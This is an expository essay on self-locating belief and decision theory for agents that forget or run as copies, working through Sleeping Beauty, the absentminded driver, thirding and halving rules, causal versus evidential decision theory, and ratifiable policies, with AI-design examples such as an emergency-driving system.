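# Pairing self-locating beliefs with decision theory in agents that forget

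## Agents that cannot tell which of their decisions they are making

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A self-locating credence is about where one currently is in the world or in one's own history. People seldom have to work one out, because they can usually check a clock or rely on memory. An agent that loses its memory between decisions, or that runs as several identical copies, can know exactly how its situation works and still not know which of its own decisions it is making. Philosophers and game theorists disagree about what such an agent should believe and how it should act on that belief, and the two disagreements are linked. Designers of AI systems face both questions, because they must give such an agent a rule for forming the belief and a rule for acting on it.

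*Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car, and *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) fills in the details. A person drives the car, but an AI system activates and takes over in emergencies, such as when the driver falls asleep at the wheel. The system keeps no record of these events, perhaps to spare the owner embarrassment or a higher insurance premium. Half of all drivers are careful and will cause one such emergency while they own the car, and the other half are careless and will cause two. When the system activates, how likely is it that the driver is careful? The answer may affect how soon the system should hand back the wheel.

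One answer is that the driver is careful with probability 1/2. Half of all drivers are careful and every car has at least one emergency, so the system has learned nothing it could not have predicted in the factory. The other answer is 1/3. In a thousand cars, the 500 careful drivers cause 500 emergencies and the 500 careless ones cause 1,000, so only a third of awakenings happen in a careful driver's car. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree over whether a system that has just woken up should think of itself as being in a random car or as facing a random emergency.

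The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares this kind of ignorance to knowing how to draw the map of the world but not where to put the "you are here" arrow. The car's system is unsure of the map too, because it does not know which kind of driver it has. If the driver is careless, the system also does not know where to put the arrow, because it cannot tell which of the two emergencies this is.

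### Trees, information sets and forgetting

Game theorists represent such problems as decision trees. A tree branches from a root to end points, each with a payoff. The agent chooses which branch to follow at a decision node, while the branch is random, with fixed probabilities, at a chance node. The car's tree has a chance node at the root, with probability 1/2 for each type of driver. The careful branch then has one decision node, and the careless branch has two in sequence.

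An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when it is at one of them. All three emergencies in the car's tree belong to one information set. The available actions must be the same at every point in the set, since otherwise the agent could use its options to tell the points apart. The agent knows the whole tree throughout and is uncertain only about where it is in the tree.

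Information sets with several points are common even when nobody forgets anything, as when a card player cannot see an opponent's hand. Imperfect recall also requires that the agent at some point lacks information it held earlier. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a footballer taking a penalty. The player chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets that choice, and chooses again just before the kick. The shot can succeed only if the two choices agree.

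*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives an exact test for perfect recall. Each decision point has a history, which lists the information sets the agent passed through and the actions it took on the way there. The agent has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set have the same history. The footballer fails the test at the second choice, where one point has "left" in its history and the other has "right". The car fails because a careless driver's first and second emergencies share an information set, but only the second has an earlier emergency in its history. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness, meaning that one course of events passes through the same information set more than once. *Conditional Recall* (2025) splits perfect recall into three requirements: players never forget what they did,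 they never forget what they knew, and past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for them. Absentmindedness makes that last distinction ambiguous, because the agent cannot tell its present decision from a past one.

An agent can be unable to tell which decision it is making even if its memory works. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who remembers every junction so far perfectly but cannot infer that this one is the seventeenth. They also recall an older interpretation, from Isbell in 1957, in which the "agent" is an organisation whose members share the same interests and act at different times on one simple set of instructions. Copies of a program can be in the same position. In another case from Conitzer and Oesterheld, half of all households install an AI system on one device and half install it on two, and each running copy has to estimate the probability that it is the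 only one in the house. The decision tree for this case has the same shape as the car's.

A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action at each information set. The car's system cannot follow a plan such as "keep the wheel the first time and hand it back the second", because both decisions belong to the same information set. If the policy involves chance, the agent randomizes independently at each visit.

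The ex ante expected utility of a policy is its expected payoff, calculated before the problem begins. To find it, multiply the probabilities along each path from the root to an end point, multiply the result by the payoff there, and add up the paths. Take a one-player tree from Tewolde and colleagues that resembles the penalty without a goalkeeper. Going right twice pays 2, going left twice pays 1, and a mismatch pays nothing. An agent that goes right with probability *a* at the first choice and *b* at the second can expect

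2*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

This is highest, at 2, when *a* and *b* are both 1, so "always right" is the ex ante optimal policy, meaning the one with the highest ex ante expected utility.

### Sleeping Beauty and the absentminded driver

Two thought experiments dominate the literature. One is Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about credence that the philosopher Adam Elga brought to wide attention in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, put her back to sleep, and wake her again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. All the awakenings feel the same to her. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

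This problem has the same structure as the car example, with heads as the careful driver and tails as the careless one, and it gets the same two answers. People who answer 1/2 are called halfers, and people who answer 1/3 are called thirders. The two camps still disagree after a quarter of a century. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) defends 1/3, arguing that "I am awake now" is new information to Beauty because she would have slept through one of the possible days. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2.

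Piccione and Rubinstein's absentminded driver problem is about action. Late at night, someone sits in a bar planning the drive home. The first exit from the highway leads into a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both means spending the night at a motel (payoff 1). The driver knows all this, and also knows that, on reaching an exit, they won't be able to tell whether it is the first or the second.

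Without randomising, the driver has two policies. "Always exit" pays 0 and "always continue" pays 1. Neither leads home, because that takes one "continue" and one "exit" at two points the driver cannot tell apart. Now let the driver continue with probability *p* at each junction. The driver leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − *p*, reaches home with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and ends up at the motel with probability *p*². The ex ante expected utility is

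0 × (1 − *p*) + 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. The payoff there is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3, the highest any policy can achieve. Tossing a fair coin at each junction gives 1.25, which is also better than either fixed plan. Even the best policy takes the driver into the disastrous area a third of the time, home only two times in nine, and to the motel otherwise.

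The payoffs and the number of junctions vary between papers. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) assigns a payoff of 1 to the second exit and 0 to every other outcome, so the best probability is 1/2 and its value is 1/4. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a road with three junctions, which makes the formula cubic.

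### Why chance helps

The driver's gain from randomising is odd, because a single agent with perfect recall never does strictly better that way. Its expected payoff from mixing two actions is an average of their expected payoffs, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two.

Piccione and Rubinstein, following Isbell, show where this reasoning fails. Suppose first that no path visits an information set twice. Then the ex ante payoff is linear in the probabilities at any one set when the others are held fixed. In the formula 2*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), for instance, the payoff is linear in *a* when *b* is fixed. A linear payoff has a maximum at one of its endpoints, so the agent can put all the weight on a best action at each set in turn without lowering the payoff. This applies to the agent in that tree, who does forget, so ordinary forgetting is not enough to make randomizing valuable to a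 single agent.

With absentmindedness, the same probability can appear twice when calculating the chance of following a path. The driver gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest when *p* is 1/2. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that any decision problem with absentmindedness can be given payoffs for which some randomised policy beats every fixed one. They choose a path that requires two different actions at the same information set and put the only prize at the end of it.

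The gain from randomising comes from tossing the coin separately at each junction. If the driver tosses a fair coin once, in the bar, and sticks to the result all night, the expected payoff is only the average of 0 and 1.

Tewolde and colleagues give a more practical example, a content recommendation system that runs on many people's phones and has no contact with its designers for a day. The designers want to find out what users like. They would learn very little from a fixed policy, which would show everyone the same thing, so they would rather have each phone choose at random.

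### Two views of what a choice settles

A credence alone does not determine what the car's system should do. The system must also settle which consequences to count when it considers keeping the wheel for a while: only those of doing so in this emergency, or also those of doing so in the other one, if there is another. Causal and evidential decision theory differ on this. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, in which the opponent runs the same program as the agent. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

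Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action with the best effects, holding fixed what it does at all other decision points. It also holds the copy's move fixed, because nothing it does now can affect that move. If the agent's credence that the copy cooperates is *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 3*q* + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever *q* is, so both copies defect and get 1 each. Conitzer remarks that the vast majority of economists and game theorists subscribe to CDT, often without knowing it.

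Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Acting one way now implies that the agent acts the same way at indistinguishable points, and that an exact copy does too. Cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting 1, so the copies cooperate. Conitzer has argued against EDT elsewhere, but he sees some merit in this reasoning when two self-driving cars of the same make meet on the road and each can drive aggressively or defensively. The philosopher Robert Nozick drew attention to the conflict between EDT and causal decision theory in 1969, and it remains unresolved.

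An absentminded agent faces the same question about its own other visits. When considering whether to leave the highway, a CDT driver imagines leaving at this junction only and keeping the old policy at the other, while an EDT driver imagines the change at both. Tewolde and colleagues point out that the two theories give the same verdict when the agent is not absentminded, because there is then no second visit over which they could differ. The question also bears on the dispute about credence, since *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* argues for 1/2 partly on the ground that CDT does not suit Beauty's situation.

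### Judging the rules by their payoff in advance

Conitzer suggested in 2019 that philosophers may never settle what Beauty should believe without first settling hard questions about time and the self, but that the choice of credence rule may not matter to someone designing an AI system that forgets, as long as the system also has the right decision theory to go with it.

The car shows how that could be. Suppose that keeping the wheel for an extra hour costs 3 if the driver is careful and gains 2 at each emergency if the driver is careless, while handing it back at once counts as 0. For the designer, who looks at the whole tree in advance, a policy of keeping the wheel is worth ½ × (−3) + ½ × (2 + 2) = ½, so the system should keep it. A system with credence 1/3 in a careful driver that reasons by CDT, one emergency at a time, gets ⅓ × (−3) + ⅔ × 2 = ⅓ and keeps it. A system with credence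 1/2 that reasons by EDT, and so counts both of a careless driver's emergencies, gets ½ × (−3) + ½ × 4 = ½ and keeps it too. But credence 1/2 with CDT gives ½ × (−3) + ½ × 2 = −½, and that system hands the wheel back. The second emergency has to enter the calculation once. It can come in through the credence or through the decision theory, and in the last case it comes in through neither. (A system that combined 1/3 with EDT would count it twice.)

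The car example doesn't establish a general result, and Conitzer offered the idea as a possibility. It rests on a 2010 result by the philosopher Rachael Briggs, who showed that in a certain class of problems, thirders who use CDT and halfers who use EDT are both safe from sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Conitzer had found difficulties for EDT in a slightly broader class. Conitzer and Oesterheld later called the matching of 1/3 with CDT and 1/2 with EDT true "to a first approximation", because each decision theory has several variants and not all of them work. Other decision trees also need general credence rules instead of the fixed numbers 1/3 and 1/2. Researchers call these rules generalised thirding and generalised double halving.

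Whether a decision theory is "right" in Conitzer's sense depends on a standard of success, and the natural standard for a designer is ex ante expected utility. Halfers and thirders rank policies the same way by this standard, because before the coin falls or the car leaves the factory, there is no question of where the agent is in the decision tree, and both camps assign the same probabilities. The designer also chooses at that moment and, as Conitzer notes, can commit the agent to a policy and might as well do so. Piccione and Rubinstein leave much about the absentminded driver open, but they call commitment to the ex ante optimum "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

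The alternative is to judge each choice by what the agent can expect from the present moment on. Tewolde and colleagues point out a technical difficulty with this approach, which is that some policies never lead to certain information sets, so the agent would need credences about being somewhere its own policy makes impossible. Choices at those information sets don't affect the ex ante payoff. They grant that the present-moment view may fit humans, who often care about how things go for them from now on, but a car maker is responsible for every emergency in its fleet.

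## Rules for assigning self-locating credence

Generalised thirding (GT) and generalised double halving (GDH) are short calculations that assign probabilities to where in the tree the agent might be. Both take as inputs the tree with its chance probabilities, the policy the agent follows, and the information set it is now in.

### The calculations

To apply GT, take each decision point in the information set and multiply the probabilities along the path that leads to it. The sum of these products is the visit frequency, the expected number of times the agent visits the set. The agent's credence that it is at a particular point *h* is then

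P(*h*) ÷ visit frequency.

GDH works with complete courses of events, meaning whole paths from the root to an end point. Discard every course that misses the information set and add up the probabilities of the rest. The total is the reach probability, the probability that the agent visits the set at least once. The credence in a remaining course *z* is

P(*z*) ÷ reach probability.

A course with five visits gets no more weight than an equally probable course with one. If the agent also needs a credence about which visit this is, Tewolde and colleagues split the credence in each course equally among its visits.

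Sleeping Beauty's tree has three decision points: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, and Tuesday after tails. She reaches each with probability 1/2, so the visit frequency is 3/2, and GT gives each point 1/2 ÷ 3/2 = 1/3. The two possible courses of events, heads and tails, both include an awakening, so the reach probability is 1. GDH therefore gives each course 1/2 and splits the tails half equally, with 1/4 for Monday and 1/4 for Tuesday.

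GT can also give a credence for a complete course of events *z*. This credence is the number of times *z* visits the set, multiplied by P(*z*) and divided by the visit frequency. If no course visits the set more than once, both rules reduce to ordinary conditional probability. So GT and GDH can disagree only when the tree involves absentmindedness, or copies of the agent that give the tree the same shape.

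Piccione and Rubinstein defined both rules in 1997, three years before Elga's paper, and called them "consistency" and "z-consistency". They based consistency on long-run frequency. If an agent plays the same problem repeatedly with the same policy, its credence in *h* should equal the fraction of its visits to the information set that are visits to *h*. They warned that the formula resembles Bayes's rule but is different, since its denominator can be greater than 1.

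### After Beauty learns that it is Monday

Suppose the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday shortly after she wakes. She is now in a new information set with two points, one after heads and one after tails, each reached with probability 1/2. Both rules now assign heads a credence of 1/2. This is an increase from 1/3 for a thirder, but GDH gives 1/2 both before and after she learns the day, hence the name "double halving".

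The philosopher David Lewis, who replied to Elga in 2001, also started from a credence of 1/2 in heads, but he then updated by ordinary conditioning. On waking, his Beauty has credence 1/2 in heads-and-Monday and 1/4 in each of the two tails awakenings. Learning that it is Monday rules out the Tuesday awakening, so her credence in heads rises to 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3. This view is called Lewisian halving.

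Double halvers cannot reach their Monday answer by conditioning on the day, so they apply the rule afresh to the new information set. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, gives a reason not to rely on conditioning here, using an example from Christopher Meacham. Someone who is sure that it is noon looks at the clock and sees that it is 12:01. The new belief contradicts the old one, and conditioning doesn't specify how to update on evidence that previously had credence zero. Briggs therefore separates beliefs about what the world is like from beliefs about where one is in it, and applies conditioning only to the former.

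Work on what observers can infer from their own existence uses a similar pair of principles. The self-indication assumption gives a hypothesis more weight in proportion to the number of observers in one's own position that it implies. Applied to awakenings, this is GT. In Briggs's version, Beauty multiplies her ordinary credence in each possible world by the number of places in it where she might be, then rescales. Under the self-sampling assumption, one reasons as if one were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in some chosen class. This gives GDH if the class contains only the awakenings that Beauty can't tell apart from this one, and Lewisian halving if it contains all her awakenings. In the Lewisian case, a randomly drawn awakening is certain to fall on Monday after heads but has only an even chance of doing so after tails, so learning that it is Monday raises her credence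 in heads to 2/3.

### Credences that depend on the policy

In the original puzzle, nothing Beauty does affects how often she wakes. But in many decision trees the agent's actions affect how many visits follow, so its credences depend on its policy. For instance, an absentminded driver who has resolved always to exit can be sure of being at the first junction.

Suppose that, after tails, the researchers wake Beauty on Tuesday only if she says "again" on Monday, which she does with probability *q*. (The word has no effect otherwise.) The three decision points now have probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and *q*/2, and the visit frequency is 1 + *q*/2. Under GT her credence in heads is

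1/2 ÷ (1 + *q*/2) = 1/(2 + *q*),

which is 1/2 if she never says "again" and 1/3 if she always does. Under GDH her credence in heads stays at 1/2, but her credence that it is Monday is 1 − *q*/4, so it falls from 1 to 3/4 as *q* rises.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that the reach probability of an information set does not depend on what the agent does at that set, because the agent first arrives there before taking any action there. This probability can still depend on what the agent does at other sets.

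The agent needs a policy to work out its credences but may want those credences to choose a policy, which is circular. Piccione and Rubinstein start with a policy, work out what an agent following it would believe, and then ask whether those beliefs would lead that agent to stick to it.

### Why thirders say 1/3

Elga argues that when Beauty wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/3. The two tails awakenings feel the same to her, and the same facts about the world hold in both, so she should find them equally likely. If she then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and the researchers can wait until Monday night to toss it. So before she learned the day, she should have found heads-and-Monday as likely as tails-and-Monday. All three awakenings are therefore equally likely, and heads is true in only one of them.

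Halfers disagree about where the thirder argument goes wrong. Lewis rejected the claim that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 once she learns it is Monday. He put it at 2/3, even though the coin is fair and has not yet been tossed. Double halfers accept 1/2 on Monday but deny that anything follows about her credence when she woke, because they don't think she moves from that credence to the Monday one by conditioning.

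The first step of the argument also has critics, and Briggs reports several of their worries. If Beauty must treat all indistinguishable positions alike, then learning that the world contains many duplicates of her should make her very confident that she is one of them. If there are infinitely many duplicates, she can't divide her credence equally among them without giving up a standard axiom of probability. And perhaps an agent with no idea where it is shouldn't have a precise credence about its location at all. These worries don't favour halving over thirding, because GT and GDH both treat the visits within one course of events as equally likely.

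Thirders argue from long-run frequency, using the count already made for the thousand cars, in which only a third of awakenings follow heads. Halfers reply that thirders have simply chosen to count awakenings instead of runs of the experiment.

Measuring the accuracy of the credence doesn't settle what to count. Let *x* be Beauty's credence in heads, with a penalty of (1 − *x*)² at an awakening after heads and *x*² at an awakening after tails. If the penalties add up over awakenings, tails incurs two of them, and the expected total is

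½(1 − *x*)² + ½ × 2*x*²,

which is lowest at *x* = 1/3. If instead Beauty averages the penalties within each run, the expected score is ½(1 − *x*)² + ½*x*², which is lowest at 1/2. Briggs links this choice to decision theory. A mistaken credence on Monday doesn't cause the same mistake on Tuesday, but it is conclusive evidence of it. So Briggs argues that supporters of causal decision theory should add the penalties up and supporters of evidential decision theory should average them.

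### Why halfers say 1/2

The main argument for 1/2 is that Beauty, like the absent-minded driver, learns nothing she couldn't have predicted beforehand. On Sunday her credence in heads was 1/2, so it should still be 1/2 when she wakes. A thirder lowers her credence to 1/3 on waking, and knows on Sunday that she will. This appears to violate the Reflection Principle, under which one's current credence should equal the credence one expects to have later.

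Thirders can reply that Beauty's situation has changed. Briggs cites the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, who pointed out that the argument also needs Beauty to have lost no information since Sunday. She has lost some, because on Sunday she knew what day it was and she no longer does.

Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, doubts that thirders violate Reflection. The charge that they do concerns Beauty's credence in heads on Monday, but when she wakes she can't tell Monday from Tuesday. If she could notice on Tuesday that nobody had woken her, she would be certain of heads. Her expected credence on Tuesday would then be ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/3 = 2/3. The average of this and Monday's 1/3 is 1/2, which was her credence on Sunday.

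The same principle is a bigger problem for Lewis's version. His Beauty knows on Sunday that, however the coin lands, on Monday she will have credence 2/3 in heads. She will know what day it is when she has that credence, so uncertainty about the date can't justify the change.

### Details that should not matter

Briggs raises a different problem for double halving, using the philosopher Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty case. A friend rolls a die on Sunday night. If the roll is odd, Beauty will see a red piece of paper when she wakes on Monday and a blue one if she wakes on Tuesday. If it is even, the colours are swapped. She learns nothing about the coin or the day from the colour she sees.

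Before the experiment there are four equally likely combinations of coin and die. If she wakes and sees red, she can rule out heads with an even roll, because her only awakening would then have been a blue one. Only one of the three remaining combinations has heads, so under GDH her credence in heads is 1/3. It is also 1/3 if she sees blue. She knew on Sunday that she would see one colour or the other, yet putting the paper in the room has lowered her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. Under GT her credence is 1/3 with or without the paper.

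Beauty doesn't even need a friend. Briggs credits the philosopher Robert Stalnaker with the observation that she could toss a coin from her own pocket ten times at each awakening. Suppose there are *n* equally likely results and that each awakening produces one independently. After heads, a given result turns up with probability 1/*n*. After tails it turns up at least once with probability 2/*n* − 1/*n*². The GDH credence in heads is therefore

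1/(3 − 1/*n*).

The halfer's credence in heads is 1/2 when *n* = 1, 0.4 after a single toss and about 0.333 after ten, so a halfer who keeps tossing a coin ends up with almost the same credence as a thirder. Briggs concludes that the thirder's rule is "stable" and the halfer's is not, but allows that this may be a weak objection because such situations are rare.

Conitzer's own example also uses evidence that seems irrelevant, and its result is harder to accept. Beauty wakes on both days, however the coins land. The researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday and show her the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday, without telling her which coin she is seeing. When she wakes and sees heads, how likely is it that the two coins match?

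The answer should surely be 1/2, because seeing one fair coin gives her no evidence about whether the other matches it. GDH gives 1/3, because heads rules out only the case in which both coins landed tails, and the coins match in one of the three equally likely cases that remain. It would also give 1/3 if she saw tails. If the researchers then tell her what day it is, her credence under GDH returns to 1/2, as she knew it would, although she has been awake and has forgotten nothing in the meantime. GT gives 1/2 throughout. Of the four awakenings at which she could see heads, two belong to the case where both coins landed heads.

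Can halfers do better with another rule? Conitzer tries one in which Beauty treats her present awakening as a random draw from all her awakenings, which amounts to self-sampling with the wider class. If both coins landed heads, she was certain to see heads. If only one did, she had an even chance. The credence that the coins match is then ¼ ÷ (¼ + ⅛ + ⅛) = 1/2, as it should be. The same rule gives heads 1/2 in Technicolor Beauty. These are the answers each rule gives:

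| | Heads, on waking | Heads, once she knows it is Monday | Heads, on seeing coloured paper | Coins match, on seeing heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GT | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| GDH | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lewisian halving (random draw from all awakenings) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The random-draw rule is odd too, because it makes what Beauty should believe on seeing heads depend on whether the researchers would have woken her to see tails. Suppose they leave her asleep on any day whose coin landed tails. On waking to heads, she now has credence 1/3 that the coins match. Conitzer thinks a halfer might be able to accept that. But the rule can also lead two people with the same information to different credences, even when they can talk to each other, a result that John Pittard has defended.

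### Dreams and accuracy

The coloured-paper and two-coin cases don't undermine Lewisian halving, but Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that the traditional version is inconsistent. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, in which she knows she is dreaming and reasons perfectly well. By Lewis's argument, her credence in heads is still 1/2, because she has learned nothing relevant since Sunday. But in the dream she can't tell which day it is, so part of that 1/2 belongs to heads-and-Tuesday. Her credence in heads-and-Monday is therefore *x*, which is less than 1/2.

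Then the researchers wake her, which rules out heads-and-Tuesday. Conditioning on this gives heads a credence of

*x*/(*x* + ½),

which is below 1/2 whenever *x* is. If the two days are equally likely in the dream and independent of the coin, *x* is 1/4 and the answer is 1/3. Lewisian halfers can't easily object to the conditioning, because they use the same method to get from 1/2 to 2/3.

Double halvers can object to it, and Ackermans doesn't claim to refute them. But to keep their credence in heads at 1/2, they would have to move all their credence in heads-and-Tuesday onto heads-and-Monday, and Ackermans gives an example against doing that. You know it is June but have no idea of the date, and someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads and today is not 1 June, you will die within five seconds. Five seconds later, you are still alive. You should be fairly sure the coin landed tails, but this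 kind of update would leave you with credence 1/2 that it landed heads and today is 1 June.

A Lewisian's obvious objection is that the real Beauty doesn't dream. Ackermans replies that remembering a dream is no evidence about the coin, so if credence should depend only on evidence, Beauty should have the same credence with or without the dream. To resist this, a Lewisian has to deny that credence should depend only on evidence.

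Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, accepts that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads to degree 1/3 but argues that her credence should still be 1/2. On this view, a rational agent carries its beliefs forward from the day before instead of working them out from scratch each morning. The best way to do this is the one the agent expects to make its beliefs most accurate.

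If Beauty considered only how accurate she would be on Monday, she would wake up certain that it was Monday and with credence 1/2 in heads. But after tails, she would also wake up on Tuesday wrongly certain that it was Monday. Schwarz therefore counts both tails awakenings and averages their accuracy. This gives the heads awakening a weight of 1/2 and each tails awakening 1/4, which are Lewis's credences. The same method gives credence 2/3 in heads once she learns that it is Monday.

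Adding accuracy scores instead of averaging them would give 1/3, so the argument depends on the case against adding. Schwarz imagines someone undecided between two physical theories, one of which implies that people constantly split into copies. Adding would make this person ever more confident in the splitting theory without any relevant new evidence. If accuracy scores are positive numbers, adding also implies that splitting into many people with terrible beliefs is better than remaining one person with excellent ones.

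Ackermans answers that the averaging method is sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. In Schwarz's version of the experiment, the researchers erase Beauty's memory only after tails. In Lewis's version, they erase her memory of Monday whether the coin lands heads or tails, so after heads she wakes on Wednesday remembering nothing since Sunday. Including that awakening in the average makes her credence in heads during the experiment 1/3. In Elga's version, where she also forgets any Tuesday awakening, it becomes 3/7.

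In a more extreme case, Beauty wakes on a million days after tails, and the researchers tell her the date on every day except the first two. Averaging then makes her almost certain of heads (0.999998) whenever she doesn't know the date, because those two days make up so little of the tails average.

Ackermans repairs the method by averaging only over awakenings that Beauty can't tell apart, which restores Lewis's answers in all these versions. But the repaired method supports halving if Beauty doesn't dream and thirding if she does. If she also cares about how accurate she will be after learning that it is Monday, weights both moments equally, and scores accuracy by squared error, her best credence in heads on waking is about 0.42. Lewisian halving can therefore be defended against the dreaming argument, but only with an accuracy standard that ignores her later beliefs.

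### What a designer can take from the dispute

A designer can ignore these rules for an agent without absentmindedness, since both GT and GDH reduce to ordinary conditional probability. If the agent may face the same decision twice, the designer must decide what goes into the calculation, and each rule requires something different.

A designer who uses GDH must specify exactly which inputs count as the same. If the system in the previous section's car receives a camera image at each emergency, the images will differ in thousands of ways that have nothing to do with the driver. If the designer treats every distinct image as a separate information set, the GDH credence in a careful driver falls from 1/2 to roughly 1/3, as it did for Beauty and her pocket coin. To keep it at 1/2, the designer would have to reduce the input to a few standard fields. With self-sampling, the designer also has to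 specify which other moments belong in the reference class. GT avoids both choices, because irrelevant detail in the input does not change its answer.

GT's credences instead depend on the number of copies. Suppose a program initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to its owner running a million identical copies of it, and otherwise expects to be the only one. Under GT, each running copy is about 99.9% confident that it is one of the million. Thirders accept this because almost all copies that reason this way are right. Under GDH, the credence stays at 1 in 1,000.

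The epistemic arguments count against GDH more than against GT, and Ackermans reports that most published positions favour 1/3. But these arguments don't settle whether an agent should base its beliefs on its present evidence or carry forward its earlier beliefs, or whether accuracy should be summed across awakenings. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, describes another approach, which is to turn the puzzle into decision problems, see which actions each credence supports, and ask whether those actions seem reasonable on reflection. As the car example showed, this test needs a decision rule as well as a credence.

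## Decision rules, worked through the absentminded driver

Suppose the absentminded driver expected to continue with probability *c* at every exit but, on reaching one, considers continuing with probability *b* instead. To evaluate *b*, a decision rule must specify whether the driver would continue with probability *b* or *c* at the other exit. The driver's credences about which exit this is also depend on the policy, so the rule must specify whether to calculate them using *b* or *c*.

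As before, when considering *b*, a CDT driver assumes the choice at the other exit is still *c*, while an EDT driver assumes it is also *b*. A CDT driver also calculates the credences about location from *c*, because the present choice can't change how the driver got here. An EDT driver calculates them from *b*, because choosing *b* now is evidence of having chosen *b* at any earlier exit.

The payoffs are still 0 for the first exit, 4 for the second and 1 for the motel, so the ex ante optimal policy is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which has an expected payoff of 4/3.

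### Ratifiable policies

Because a CDT driver's credences depend on *c*, the driver has to test candidate policies one at a time. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call a policy ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it has no reason to do anything else. To check a policy, the agent first assumes that it follows the policy and works out its credences. It then calculates the value of each action at the present decision point, assuming that all its other decisions follow the policy. The policy is ratifiable if every action it might select has the highest value. A policy that mixes two actions can therefore be ratifiable only if they have equal value, because otherwise the agent would have reason to take only the better one.

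A ratifiable policy is a fixed point of this calculation, meaning that if the agent puts the policy in, it is among the recommendations that come out. With only two actions, the agent can easily find the fixed points by calculating the difference in value between the actions for each *p* from 0 to 1. Any *p* at which the difference is zero is ratifiable, and the agent checks the two endpoints separately.

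Some decision trees have several ratifiable policies, some of which can be bad. In the two-choice tree from the first section, going right twice yields 2, going left twice yields 1, and a mismatch yields nothing. "Always left" is ratifiable because an agent that expects to go left at one choice would get nothing instead of 1 by going right at the other.

There may also be no ratifiable policy. If the driver can't randomise, for example, expecting to follow either plan gives them a reason to do the opposite. A driver who expects always to continue thinks they are equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving now is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. A driver who expects always to leave is sure that this is the first exit, where leaving is worth 0 and continuing is worth 4, because they expect to leave at the next one.

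An EDT driver doesn't need this test. The driver already calculates the value of *b* assuming that they follow *b* throughout, so they can compare all the policies directly and choose the best.

### The paradox at the exit

Piccione and Rubinstein first present their paradox for a driver who can't randomise. In the bar, the best plan is to continue at every exit, for a payoff of 1. At an exit, the driver thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving appears to be worth 2. But the driver always knew they would reach an exit, and their preferences haven't changed, so they seem to have no reason to abandon the plan. If they also realise that they would have left at an earlier exit, they must conclude that this is the first one and that they should continue after all.

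Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. A driver who planned *p* = 2/3 is certain to reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so the visit frequency is 5/3 and the GT credence in the first exit is 3/5. Suppose the driver now considers continuing with probability *b* at this exit and at any later one. From the first exit this is worth 4*b* − 3*b*², as it was in the bar. From the second it is worth 4(1 − *b*) + *b*, or 4 − 3*b*. With the credence held at 3/5, the expected payoff is

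3/5 × (4*b* − 3*b*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*b*) = 8/5 + (6/5)*b* − (9/5)*b*².

This is highest at *b* = 1/3, where it is 9/5. Keeping to the plan is worth only 8/5, so the driver wants to switch.

The driver would abandon this new policy too. Someone who expects to continue with probability 1/3 has credence 3/4 in being at the first exit, and by the same calculation now prefers to continue with probability 1/2. A driver who expects 1/2 prefers 5/12. In general, a driver who expects *c* prefers (4 − 3*c*)/6, so repeating the calculation gives values that alternate above and below 4/9 and converge to it. Under this reasoning, 4/9 is the only policy that a driver who expects to follow it would also prefer, and Piccione and Rubinstein call it time consistent. Its ex ante value is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the driver could get by tossing a fair coin at each exit.

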